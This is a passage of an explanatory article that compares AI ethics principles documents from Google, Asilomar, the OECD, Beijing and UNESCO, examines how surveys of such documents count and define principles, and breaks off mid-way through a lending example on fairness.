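# AI Ethics Principles Documents: Where They Agree, Where They Differ, and Whether They Change Practice

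## What AI ethics principles documents are and how they multiplied

An AI ethics principles document is a text in which an organisation publishes the values or rules that artificial intelligence should follow. Since about 2016, governments, companies, professional societies, universities and campaign groups have issued hundreds of them. They range in length from one web page to forty pages or more, but the same few values recur: fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability. Researchers have compared the texts and tried to find out whether publishing them changed how anyone builds or uses AI.

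### One document, clause by clause

In June 2018 Google published *AI at Google: our principles*, which is short enough to go through whole. It opens with seven objectives:

1. *Be socially beneficial.* Google will go ahead where it believes that the likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks.
2. *Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias.* Google will try to avoid unjust effects on people, particularly over traits such as race, gender, income or belief. It concedes that telling fair from unfair bias is not always simple.
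3. *Be built and tested for safety.* Google will follow good practice from safety research and, "in appropriate cases", test systems in constrained settings and monitor them after release.
4. *Be accountable to people.* Users will get appropriate opportunities for feedback, explanation and appeal, and humans will keep appropriate control.
5. *Incorporate privacy design principles.* Google will give opportunity for notice and consent and favour designs with privacy safeguards.
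6. *Uphold high standards of scientific excellence.* Google will work with others and share what it learns.
7. *Be made available for uses that accord with these principles.* Before supplying a technology, Google will consider its main purpose, how unique it is, the scale of its use, and whether Google is selling a general tool or building something to order.

Google then lists four kinds of application it will not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It adds that it will continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue.

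These promises vary widely in how easily an outsider could check them. An outsider could tell whether a contract complies with the clause on weapons. But objectives three to five depend on the word "appropriate", which leaves the judgement to Google, and the exclusion of harmful technologies lets Google proceed if it believes that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. Google called the whole list "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not specify how the company would answer for keeping to them, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. The list, which Google has since rewritten, came without an enforcement mechanism, meaning a named body or procedure that can detect a breach of a document and attach a consequence to it.

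### Soft law, binding law and two kinds of agreement

Google's list is soft law, which means published norms that no court or regulator can enforce. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, issues both binding law and soft law. Its Decisions bind every member that did not abstain, but for AI it chose a Recommendation, which expresses a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best to follow it.

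Some scholars also define soft law by its influence. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), a report for the Council of Europe, describes it as persuasive text that can influence decisions in a way comparable to binding regulation. That may be true of some documents, but it is a claim about their effects, which a definition cannot establish.

The word "binding" is also used more loosely. The *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, a list of 167 documents compiled by the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch, includes among its "binding agreements" both Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a government instrument, and the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica's statement of its own principles. A company can bind its staff with internal rules that no regulator backs.

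Agreement between documents can also be weak or strong. Verbal convergence, the weaker kind, means that many documents use the same words for their principles. Substantive convergence means that they require the same conduct in the same cases. On privacy, for example, Google offers an opportunity for notice and consent, with "appropriate" control over the use of data, while the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) give people a right to access, manage and control the data they generate. A firm that obtained a user's consent and then refused her a copy of her data could argue that it had met Google's standard, but it would plainly have broken the Asilomar one. Ienca and Vayena found that the issuers of 116 documents tended to agree on generic principles but disagreed sharply over what to do in practice.

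### From Asilomar to the OECD revision

AI ethics principles documents existed before the boom in their numbers. AlgorithmWatch's list includes a set of robotics principles from a British research council, dated 2010. The Asilomar principles were an early landmark of the boom. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, brought researchers from universities and industry to a conference in California. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), its staff had condensed a long list of published views into draft principles and surveyed the participants beforehand. Small groups then revised the drafts, and a final survey measured support for each version. The final list contains 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. Five concern research, thirteen ethics and values,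 and five the longer term, including superintelligence.

A 90% threshold favours principles that people with different views can all accept. One of the 23 principles warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. The computer scientist Dan Weld agreed with it but was bothered by it, because he thought talk of superhuman AI distracted from nearer problems such as job loss. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, took it as a reason to assume that AI will become maximally capable and to prepare accordingly.

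Google's principles came out of a dispute with its staff over Project Maven, a programme under which the company was developing AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and dozens resigned in May. Google published the principles on 7 June, days after confirming that it would not renew the contract.

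In 2019 official bodies issued principles too, several of them within a few weeks of each other. The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written by independent experts convened by the European Commission, came out on 8 April. As Ó Fathaigh (2019) explains in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the guidelines turn four abstract principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, explicability) into seven requirements for AI systems, and those requirements into a practical assessment list for developers and deployers. The EU's binding AI Act came later.

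On 22 May 2019, ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which more than 50 experts had helped prepare over four meetings. Its five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Five further recommendations, addressed to governments, cover areas such as research funding and skills.

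The G20, which includes China, India and Russia, took up the OECD text in June. In its annex, the G20 (2019) "supports" the five principles but only "takes note" of the recommendations to governments, and the G20 ministers' statement calls the principles non-binding. It is therefore a little strong to say, as people often do, that the G20 "adopted" the principles. Still, large states outside the OECD had endorsed the same vocabulary.

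On 25 May, three days after the OECD vote, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting, and Tsinghua and Peking universities were among the endorsers. Much of the content overlaps with the European text, including privacy, fairness, transparency and control of risks. The fifteen principles also advise caution about applications that may have huge effects on employment, and encourage research on the risks of superintelligence.

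UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* on 23 November 2021, giving it the widest membership of any AI ethics principles document. According to UN News (2021), UNESCO's head, Audrey Azoulay, said that states were responsible for applying it and that UNESCO would ask them to report regularly on their progress. Reporting can expose a government that does nothing, but it does not penalise that government.

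The OECD then revised its own text on 3 May 2024, after a five-year review. The new version adds that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm, and it addresses misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability more directly. By then, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the principles, according to the OECD's note *Evolving with innovation*.

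### The size of the wave, and who made it

Jessica Fjeld, who led a Harvard comparison of such documents, recalled that in early 2018 she seemed to hear of a new set of AI principles "every other day" (*Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, Berkman Klein Center). Two surveys support her impression. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) analysed 200 documents, of which 129 (64.5%) date from 2017 to 2019 and 61 from 2018 alone. Ienca and Vayena, who started from other lists, also found a peak in 2018.

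The fall in the number of recorded documents after 2019 may mean that fewer were published, or that fewer people were collecting them. Corrêa and colleagues drew heavily on an inventory that AlgorithmWatch last updated in April 2020 and closed to submissions in 2024 for lack of funding.

Corrêa and colleagues suggest that a handful of scandals contributed to the increase, along with growing investment in AI research. In 2016 journalists reported on COMPAS, software that scores the risk that American defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, it was almost twice as likely to label black defendants as higher risk as it was white defendants. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and the public learned that Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent to target political advertising. These events are plausible background, and Corrêa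 and colleagues claim no more than that. The two events of 2018 came too late to have started the increase, which was already under way in 2017, but they may well have added to it. The evidence for what prompted a single document can be better, as with the petition at Google.

Many kinds of organisations issue AI ethics principles. In Ienca and Vayena's corpus, which leaves out intergovernmental bodies, government agencies issued 39 documents, companies and their alliances 36, academic and research institutions 28, and non-governmental organisations 13. AlgorithmWatch's list also includes documents from engineers' associations, trade unions and a Vatican academy.

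Whom the issuer addresses matters just as much. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recorded the audience of each document they collected. The AI company DeepMind wrote its principles for itself, the British Institute of Business Ethics wrote for firms that use AI, and Norway's data protection authority wrote for developers, suppliers, users and public authorities. Issuers can be checked for broken promises only if they made commitments about their own conduct. Corrêa and colleagues classed 24% of their corpus as self-regulation or voluntary commitment and 56% as recommendations only, so such a check can cover only a minority of principles documents.

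### What organisations publish now

AI developers have since added other kinds of document. A frontier safety framework is a company's plan for severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, are early examples. The company names dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with making biological weapons, and says how it will test for them and what safeguards it will add if a model crosses a threshold. These if-then commitments give an outsider with access to the test results something definite to check, but they mostly leave out fairness and privacy. Developers also write long statements of how a model itself should behave, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI a Model Spec. The developer uses the text to train or evaluate the model, and testers can compare the model's answers with it. A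 list of values like Google's has no thresholds and no role in training, so any effect it has must come through people.

### How a text could change an outcome

Suppose a firm that sells software for screening job applications publishes the sentence "our systems will avoid unfair bias". Several things must happen before that sentence helps an applicant. Managers must turn it into an internal rule, and someone must build a tool or set up a review that applies the rule to actual products. Someone with authority must then change the product because of what the tool or review found, and the changed product must treat applicants better once employers use it.

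| Step | In the example | Studies that observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The firm publishes its sentence on bias | Surveys of documents; comparisons of their wording |
| Internal rule | No model ships until staff have compared its selection rates for men and women | Interviews and questionnaires with practitioners |
| Tool or review | A test script computes the rates and a committee reads them | Interviews and questionnaires; engineering files |
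| Decision | A manager delays the release and orders new training data | Experiments; engineering files; checks of company conduct |
| Outcome | Qualified women stop losing interviews to a faulty score | Checks of company conduct, in some cases; measurements on the people affected |

Practitioners are the people who design, build, test or manage AI systems at work. The principles-to-practice gap is the difference between a stated principle and what they do, and it can arise at any stage. The firm may never turn the principle into a rule, or may write a rule that nobody can test. The manager may see a bad result and release the system anyway. Even a good decision can fail if employers use the system's scores in a way the testers did not foresee. Few documents help with the intermediate stages. Corrêa and colleagues found practical tools for carrying out the principles in only 2% of the documents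 they studied.

The methods differ in what they can establish. A survey of documents shows only what organisations wrote. Interviews can show what happens inside a firm, but they depend on the memory and candour of the people who agree to talk. Engineering files, such as code and developers' problem reports, record work as it happened but seldom the reasons for it. An experiment that shows a code of ethics to only some participants can isolate the text's effect on a decision, but the decision is usually hypothetical, with no career or deadline at stake.

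Checks of company conduct compare a published promise with what the company later did. They can reveal a breach, but they prove much less when conduct matches the promise, because the company might have acted the same way out of fear of a lawsuit or bad press, or because it never wanted to do what the promise ruled out. The same difficulty affects accusations of ethics washing, which means publishing ethical commitments to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct to match. To prove such an accusation, a critic needs evidence of motive as well as conduct.

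A principles document can also take effect through law rather than through the firm that wrote it. Lawmakers may borrow its definitions or requirements, and a regulator may then impose them on companies that never signed any such document. A researcher who looked only inside companies would miss this influence, because the evidence is in legislative drafts, consultations and statutes.

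## Counting the principles: surveys of documents

Several research teams have counted the values in AI ethics principles documents. Transparency, fairness, accountability, privacy and safety rank at or near the top of every count, but the percentages vary widely. Privacy appears in 56% of the documents in one survey and 97% in another. Much of the gap comes from decisions the researchers made before counting.

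### From a search to a percentage

Researchers find documents to survey through search engines, lists compiled by others, and the references in documents they already have. For their 2019 survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena recorded how they found each document. They found DeepMind's principles by following citations, and a report by the French data protection authority through a page of links. They found the Institute of Business Ethics' paper beyond the thirtieth result of a web search.

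Inclusion rules then decide which documents stay in the corpus, the set of documents that the survey analyses. For *Mapping AI Ethics*, Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024) began with 730 documents that earlier surveys and lists had cited. They could access 677 of these, of which 608 were final versions in English. Of the 608, 510 dealt with AI and its ethics, and 436 set out what ought to happen without being laws or technical standards. Accepting other languages or binding rules would have changed the corpus.

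The third step is coding, which means sorting passages of text into categories by stated rules so that they can be counted. Google, for example, promises to give users appropriate opportunities for feedback, explanation and appeal. A coder might attach one label to "explanation" and another to "appeal". Coding usually produces dozens of labels, so the researchers merge them into a few principles. Jobin and her co-authors put explainability under transparency, and the chance to challenge a decision under justice and fairness. By those rules, Google's promise, which it placed under accountability, could count towards two other principles.

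The last step is counting, which is usually crude. The survey records whether each document mentions a principle and reports the share that do. Every document counts equally, whatever its length, although a coder is likely to find more principles in a longer one. One survey includes both Microsoft's 75-word list of principles and a 108,092-word volume by the engineers' association IEEE.

### Four surveys

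Jobin and colleagues analysed 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016, and sorted their contents into eleven principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other six principles each appeared in fewer than half of the documents, ranging from beneficence (doing good) in 41 to solidarity in 6.

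In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, the philosopher Thilo Hagendorff (2019) surveyed far fewer documents, choosing ones that mattered internationally. He searched six databases for texts no more than five years old. He dropped those that concerned only one country, but kept American, Chinese and EU documents because he regarded the three as AI "superpowers". He also dropped most company policies, apart from a few that the media had made famous, such as those of Google and IBM. He counted an issue only if the document discussed it in at least a paragraph, unless the whole document consisted of brief mentions. Privacy, accountability and fairness were the most common issues, each counted in 17 documents.

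Sources disagree on whether Hagendorff studied 21 documents or 22, because there are two versions of the paper. The 2019 preprint covers 21. *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace*, which cites the 2020 journal article, gives 22. Corrêa and colleagues give 21 but report that Hagendorff's three leading principles appeared in 77% of documents and transparency in 68%. Those percentages fit 17 and 15 documents out of 22, whereas the same counts out of 21 would be 81% and 71%. Apparently someone divided the preprint's counts by the later total.

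Jessica Fjeld's team at Harvard also chose prominent documents, 36 of them, for *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They left out texts that only described AI and texts on a single application such as facial recognition. They kept the number small partly to show the documents side by side in one chart. They identified 47 principles and grouped them under eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document. Privacy and accountability each appeared in 97%, transparency and explainability in 94%, safety and security in 81%, and professional responsibility in 78%. Human control of technology and the promotion of human values each appeared in 69%.

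Corrêa and colleagues objected to choosing documents by prominence, arguing that a survey meant to describe the whole world's views should include as many documents as possible. Their 200 documents come from 37 countries and include texts on robotics, data science and software, which Hagendorff and Fjeld had left out. Members of the team each read a share of the documents, starting from a list of principles drawn from earlier surveys, and one person then went over the whole set. The team kept a category if it had more than ten mentions and could not be merged into another without changing the other's meaning, which left 17. Their argument against prominence is sound for finding out what organisations around the world have said, but weaker for finding out which texts are likely to influence anyone, since a little-read company page then counts as much as the OECD's recommendation.

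The table shows the percentage of documents in each corpus that include each of the five leading groups of principles. The figures for Fjeld's survey are as quoted by Corrêa and colleagues, and those for Hagendorff's come from his preprint.

| Principle | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Hagendorff (21) | Fjeld and colleagues (36) | Corrêa and colleagues (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 71% | 94% | In the top five |
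| Justice, fairness | 81% | 81% | 100% | In the top five |
| Responsibility, accountability | 71% | 81% | 97% | In the top five |
| Safety, security, avoiding harm | 71% | 71% | 81% | 78% |
| Privacy | 56% | 81% | 97% | 68.5% |

The counts within a row are not always directly comparable. Hagendorff found explainability in 10 documents and counted it separately from transparency, while the other three teams combined the two. The fourth row also groups categories that the teams defined differently.

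Corrêa and colleagues make some small inconsistent statements in a 2024 preprint of their survey. They say in one place that 66% of the documents name no author and in another that 64% do not. They describe the corpus as covering six languages, then say that the team could read four, and then name five. They also give the share of documents that concentrate on long-term risks as both 1.5% and 2%, but this is only rounding, since 1.5% of 200 is three documents. None of these slips affects the counts of principles, and the team released its dataset, so other researchers can recount everything.

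### Why privacy scores 56% in one survey and 97% in another

The surveys report different percentages for privacy largely because the researchers chose different documents and defined the category differently. The percentages do not measure how much the world's organisations care about privacy, so the surveys do not contradict one another.

The choice of documents explains much of the spread. The two surveys of prominent documents have the highest figures for privacy, 81% and 97%, even though Hagendorff ignored passing mentions. Gornet and colleagues found 18 of his 21 documents in the larger corpus used by Jobin and her co-authors, which allows a rough check. Hagendorff found privacy in 17 of his 21 documents, so at least 14 of the 18 shared ones (78%) must discuss it. Jobin's team found privacy in 47 documents. If those included the same 14, then at most 33 of the other 66 documents in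 its corpus, or 50%, discussed privacy.

The famous documents seem to mention privacy much more often than the rest, which is not surprising, because a company or international body that writes a general list of principles tends to cover every standard topic. But Jobin's corpus also contains a Finnish ministry's report on work and employment, a paper on gender inclusion, and the American Medical Association's policy on AI in health care. The writer of a report on employment may leave out privacy without thinking it unimportant.

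Grouping principles into themes raises the figure further. Fjeld's team placed eight principles under the theme of privacy, among them consent, control over the use of data, a right to erasure, and privacy by design. A document counted towards the theme if it contained any of the eight. Suppose each principle appeared in only 35% of documents, independently of the others. The chance that a document contained none of them would be 0.65⁸, or about 3%, so the theme would reach 97% even though each principle would be missing from almost two-thirds of documents.

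In real documents, though, the eight parts of the privacy theme tend to appear together, because an organisation that writes about consent is also likely to write about erasure. The more they cluster, the more common each has to be for the theme to reach 97%. Even so, a theme can never score lower than its most common part and will usually score higher, so a reader cannot tell from the 97% figure how many of the 36 documents ask for consent.

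The surveys also define their categories differently. Jobin and her co-authors counted a document under privacy if it referred to privacy or to personal or private information. They put consent under freedom and autonomy, while Fjeld and her colleagues put it under privacy. A guideline that told developers to obtain users' consent, but did not otherwise mention privacy or personal data, would therefore count as a privacy document in Fjeld's survey and an autonomy document in Jobin's. Corrêa and colleagues also associate informed consent with privacy, along with anonymity and collecting as little data as possible. That may be one reason their figure for privacy is higher than Jobin's, although they also chose their documents differently.

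It is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap comes from selection and how much from grouping unless one team codes the same documents under both schemes. But the 41-point difference between 56% and 97% clearly does not measure a change in opinion, and anyone who quotes either figure should also give the corpus and the definition.

### What counts as a mention

The broadest of Jobin's leading categories is probably non-maleficence, a term from medical ethics for the duty not to harm patients. The survey's codes for it include harm, prevention, safety, security, protection, precaution and integrity. A software company's promise to protect its servers against hackers would count, as would a campaign group's demand for a ban on a dangerous use of AI. Sixty documents qualified, but some may have mentioned only security, so it does not follow that 60 issuers accepted a duty to do no harm.

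Corrêa and colleagues grouped the principles differently. They put safety and security with reliability and trustworthiness, in a category that reached 78%, and put the duty to avoid harm with the duty to do good. They reported that their top five resembled those of Jobin and Hagendorff "with the addition of" the reliability group. Many of the sentences that Jobin's team would have counted as non-maleficence have a different label in this scheme, so the addition does not show that organisations had lost interest in avoiding harm and taken up reliability instead.

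Transparency and justice are broad categories. Jobin's codes for transparency include "communication" and "showing", and those for justice include accessibility, consistency, legal remedy and the absence of bias. A broad enough category will appear in most long documents, which is a separate problem from issuers meaning different things by the same word.

Coders also have to make decisions that no list of codes can settle. Google's fourth objective is headed "Be accountable to people", but Google has no mark for accountability in Hagendorff's document-by-document table of results. It has marks for privacy, fairness, safety, the common good, human oversight, and military or dual use. Presumably he read the text under the heading, which covers feedback, appeal and human control, and coded it as human oversight. That reading is defensible because Google named nobody who would answer for a breach.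 If he had gone by headings, accountability would have appeared in 18 documents and ranked first alone, instead of tying with privacy and fairness at 17.

With only 21 documents, one judgement can change the ranking. A larger corpus is less sensitive to a single decision, but not to a habit of reading that affects every document. Researchers can test for this by having several people code the same texts independently. Gornet and colleagues tested their decisions about which documents to include in their corpus by having three of the four team members blindly review a tenth of the candidates a second time. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, on which 1 means that the coders always agree and 0 means that they agree no more often than by chance. They scored 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.85. This agreement is good but not perfect, even though deciding whether to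 include a document seems simpler than deciding whether a passage about appeals concerns accountability, fairness or oversight.

In the survey by Corrêa and colleagues, one person reviewed everybody's work and the team discussed doubtful cases. This makes the coding more uniform, but it gives no estimate of how often a different reviewer would have disagreed. The team acknowledges that its categories are open to interpretation.

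### Four surveys are not four independent confirmations

Four teams found much the same leading principles, but they read many of the same documents, so their results are not four independent confirmations.

Gornet and colleagues published a table showing how many documents the surveys share. They count 83 documents in Jobin's survey and 37 in Fjeld's, each one off from the total in the original paper. Jobin's corpus includes 20 of Fjeld's 37 documents, and Hagendorff's includes 12. AlgorithmWatch's list contains 74 of Jobin's 83, 18 of Hagendorff's 21 and 27 of Fjeld's 37.

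The largest of the four surveys, by Corrêa and colleagues, drew on AlgorithmWatch's list and on *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, a collection that grew out of a survey by Yi Zeng, who also led the drafting of the Beijing principles. Gornet and colleagues count 159 documents in AlgorithmWatch's list and 83 in Zeng's survey, with 50 in both, for a total of 192 different documents. The two sources may therefore have supplied most of the 200 documents in Corrêa's corpus, although the team also searched the web.

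If Corrêa's corpus includes all 74 documents that appear in both Jobin's survey and AlgorithmWatch's list, they make up 37% of it. Jobin's and Corrêa's surveys would then agree to some extent even if all the other documents stated different principles. Such agreement suggests that separate teams read the same texts in a similar way, but it is weak evidence about documents that neither team collected.

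The rest of the corpus might differ considerably, for example on privacy. Suppose again that all 74 are in Corrêa's corpus, and that 56% of them (about 41) mention privacy, the same share as in Jobin's whole corpus. Corrêa and colleagues collected 137 descriptions of privacy, which leaves about 96 for the other 126 documents, or 76%. We cannot tell from the published totals whether the documents that Jobin's team did not have mention privacy much more often, or whether Corrêa's team applied the label more generously to all of them.

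Language also limits which documents a survey can include. Gornet and colleagues accepted only documents in English and excluded unofficial translations, because a translator's ideas might be mistaken for the writers' own. Corrêa and colleagues could use texts written in or translated into English, French, German, Portuguese or Spanish. They suspect this limit is partly why they found so few documents from China and India.

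The later teams also knew what the earlier ones had found. Corrêa and colleagues gave their readers a starting list of 17 candidate principles taken from previous surveys. The team then merged some candidates and added others, such as labour rights and truthfulness, and the final list also had 17 entries. Starting from a list saves time and makes comparison easier, but it may also lead readers to look hardest for the values that earlier surveys reported.

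The documents are also not independent of one another. In 2018 a European group called AI4People drew up five principles after reviewing six existing documents. Four of the five are the usual principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, 2025). AI4People added "explicability", which requires both that people can understand a system and that someone answers for it.

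Jobin's corpus contains AI4People's text and, by Gornet's count, all six of the documents that AI4People relied on. The survey therefore counts six texts and a summary of them as seven separate documents. It also includes the guidelines of the European Commission's expert group, which share AI4People's term "explicability", a word unusual enough to suggest borrowing.

Successive versions of a text have a similar effect. Jobin's team counted a draft and the first full edition of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* as two documents, and also counted three yearly reports from the AI Now Institute, an American research centre. Hagendorff included two versions of the IEEE text and the same three AI Now reports, so these two organisations supplied five of his 21 documents. He left out a book on ethical guidelines on the ground that it only repeated the Asilomar principles. Applying that rule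 strictly would remove other texts too. For instance, a corpus that held both the OECD's recommendation and the G20's annex would count one set of principles twice.

These cases show that copying happens, but not how common it is. The overlap table measures which documents the surveys share, and two surveys can share a document without any issuer having copied another. To measure copying, a researcher would have to search the full texts for matching passages, or trace which documents cite which, and then compare the dates. The 436 texts that Gornet and colleagues assembled to study vocabulary would be a reasonable starting point. Their study found three broad families of documents, concerned with technology, with regulation, and with innovation and business.

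A tenth document that copies an earlier list is weak evidence that ten organisations considered the matter and arrived at the same view. The percentages measure how widely a vocabulary has spread, not how many organisations reached it independently. Copied agreement still has some value, because governments that endorse the OECD's wording have made a choice, and shared wording may be what an international body wants.

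### Whether the ranking has changed

Corrêa and colleagues sorted their corpus by year and found that the leading principle changed. In 2014 fairness, reliability and dignity led, and transparency was not among the top ten. Accountability, beneficence and privacy drew more attention in 2016, and accountability led in 2017. Transparency led in 2018, the year with the most documents.

The early part of this sequence rests on little evidence, because only a few of the documents can date from 2014, and adding two or three could change the order. The rise of transparency by 2018 is more credible because it rests on far more documents.

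Hagendorff noticed that the most common principles tend to be those for which engineers already have technical remedies, such as software that detects bias or explains a model's output. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that transparency is common for a similar reason. Research on making models interpretable had a long history and some solid results, so organisations that raised the problem already had some idea how to solve it. The explanation is plausible, but it does not fit all of Hagendorff's counts. The common good, which no software can measure or repair, appears in 15 of his documents, as many as transparency or safety.

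A change in who was publishing could also have altered the order. In Corrêa's corpus, the leading concern is transparency among government bodies (89.5%), reliability and safety among companies (87.5%), and fairness among civil society organisations (88.2%). If governments published a larger share of the documents than the year before, transparency would rise even if no organisation had changed its priorities.

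Differences between regions are no more stable. According to *Mapping AI Ethics*, *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) found that documents from every region cite transparency widely, with confidentiality also prominent in North America, fairness and security in Europe, and accountability in Asia. But Corrêa and colleagues found that accountability dropped to sixth place in Asia with 70%, behind beneficence and non-maleficence with 74%. The two surveys used different documents and categories, and a gap of four percentage points in a regional subset is too small to support a claim about Asian values.

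Surveys since 2020 have generally found the same principles in a slightly different order. Papademas and colleagues compared ten reviews published between 2018 and 2024. One of them, by Franzke (2022), covered 70 guidelines and found transparency, privacy and accountability to be the dominant principles. Another, by Khan and colleagues (2022), put fairness alongside those three. The seven most frequent groups of principles across the ten reviews are transparency, fairness, privacy, accountability, safety, human control and professional responsibility. They correspond closely to the European expert group's seven requirements.

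However, this comparison is weaker evidence of lasting agreement than the number of reviews suggests. Papademas and colleagues counted reviews, not documents, so a famous text such as Google's can be counted several times. In one of the ten reviews, Attard-Frost and colleagues (2023) looked for four principles they had chosen in advance (fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency), so those four were bound to be their result. In another, Laine and colleagues (2024) reviewed academic articles on auditing AI, not principles documents. They added sustainability, dignity and solidarity to their list for completeness, although none of the articles mentioned them explicitly.

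Corrêa's corpus is also limited by its age, since most of its documents predate the wide use of chatbots that can write fluently on almost any subject. Corrêa and colleagues remarked in 2023 that generative AI had made much of the guidelines' discussion outdated. The top five principles have been steady across surveys, but those surveys have largely counted again the documents from a single boom in publication.

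## Comparing meanings: the same word, different demands

Two organisations can both promise fairness, and be counted together in a survey, but build systems that treat the same applicant differently. A count can't show this difference, but Jobin and colleagues also compared what issuers ask for under each shared word. They attached 3,457 labels to passages in their 84 documents, 1,180 of them concerning ethical principles, and found that issuers differed over what a principle means, why it matters, whom and what it covers, and how to carry it out.

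### Four kinds of divergence

Transparency was the most common principle in that survey. Most issuers use it to call for disclosure, but they differ over what should be disclosed. As Jobin and colleagues read the documents, Britain's Royal College of Physicians asks for the evidence behind the use of an AI tool, Sony for the tool's possible impact, DeepMind for investments in AI, and a Council of Europe commission on the courts for source code. A company could meet all these demands at some expense. But it could also disclose only a paragraph about likely impact and still call itself transparent in a sense that a published document supports.

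Corrêa and colleagues found a sharper contrast between issuers who treat transparency as a duty to explain decisions to people and those who treat it as an ability to look "under the hood" of the system. A bank that tells a rejected applicant "your income is too low for this loan" may have done its duty to explain, although nobody outside the bank can check whether income decided the matter. Giving an auditor full access to the model would allow that check, but it wouldn't by itself tell the applicant why the bank turned her down.

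Issuers also give different reasons for the same principle. IBM and Deutsche Telekom want transparency because it builds trust. Access Now and Amnesty International, in their Toronto Declaration on discrimination, want it for legal reasons and to limit harm. The reason affects how far the duty extends. Suppose a company discovers that its software wrongly rejects older applicants at a high rate. If transparency is meant to build trust, publishing the figure may seem self-defeating, but if it is meant to help people seek a legal remedy, they need that figure most. Issuers also differ on how much trust is desirable. IBM considered trust indispensable for AI to fulfil its potential, while CERNA, a French commission on research ethics in computing, warned against trusting AI too much.

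The documents also differ on privacy, which G7 leaders treated as a value to uphold and Telefónica treated as a right to protect. A government can weigh a value against the benefits of a new service, but it usually needs consent or a law to override a right.

The documents also differ on who or what AI should benefit. Deutsche Telekom emphasizes benefits to its customers. UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, includes the planet, and the University of Montréal's declaration includes all sentient creatures. Software that helps a poultry farm crowd more birds into a shed could therefore benefit the customer but fall short of the Montréal declaration's standard.

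Issuers also disagree about who must answer for harm. Microsoft's chatbot guidelines hold developers responsible, while the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, names institutions. Sage, a British accounting software company, proposed holding AI itself accountable, much as one would a person, but the British research council's robotics principles hold only humans responsible. Corrêa and colleagues found the same split in their larger corpus, where documents assign responsibility to developers, users or the algorithms. These positions are incompatible, unlike the different lists of things to disclose. The difference matters to anyone seeking compensation, because an algorithm has no money and a user may have had no way to spot the fault.

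Jobin and colleagues did not count how many of the variations they found are contradictions and how many are differences of emphasis. Their reading therefore shows that documents can use the same words and still disagree seriously, but it does not measure how much of the apparent agreement would hold if tested.

Finally, the documents differ on method. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly propose audits to make AI transparent, while companies mostly propose technical solutions. Google offers notice and consent to protect people's freedom. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, goes further and wants organisations not to collect or spread data without informed consent.

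Corrêa and colleagues, discussing Fjeld's survey, also contrast how two government texts from 2018 treat consent. India's national strategy said that the population must become massively aware before people can effectively consent to the collection of their data. A box that users tick without reading would probably fail that standard. A Chinese white paper on AI standardisation mentioned that AI can obtain more information about people than they consented to give. Corrêa and colleagues take this to mean that a breach of informed consent would not undermine privacy. That reading is doubtful, because a statement about what AI can do may equally be a warning, and the passage that Fjeld's team quoted from the white paper does not fit the permissive interpretation. The contrast is weak evidence that the Chinese and Indian governments disagreed about consent.

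A document could remove much of this uncertainty by including a checklist, a test or software for applying the principle, but few do. Corrêa and colleagues found practical tools in 2% of documents, or about four out of 200. Hagendorff found technical methods in 9% of a much smaller corpus, which would be two documents. In most cases the reader has to choose a meaning, and the reader is often the company whose product is in question.

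### Two lenders, two meanings of fairness

Fairness is the principle where the choice of meaning has the clearest consequences. Jobin and colleagues found that companies refer to fairness and unwanted bias much more readily than to discrimination, which has a legal definition in many countries. Even people who agree that a fair predictive system treats two groups alike can define "alike" in different ways, and it can be mathematically impossible for a system to satisfy all of these definitions.

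Suppose a lender uses software to predict which applicants will default, and refuses everyone the software flags. The base rate, meaning the share of applicants who would default if they got a loan, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The software is equally reliable for both groups in two respects: 80% of the people it flags would default, and it misses 20% of the people who would default. For 1,000 applicants from each group, these rates determine the following results.

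| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
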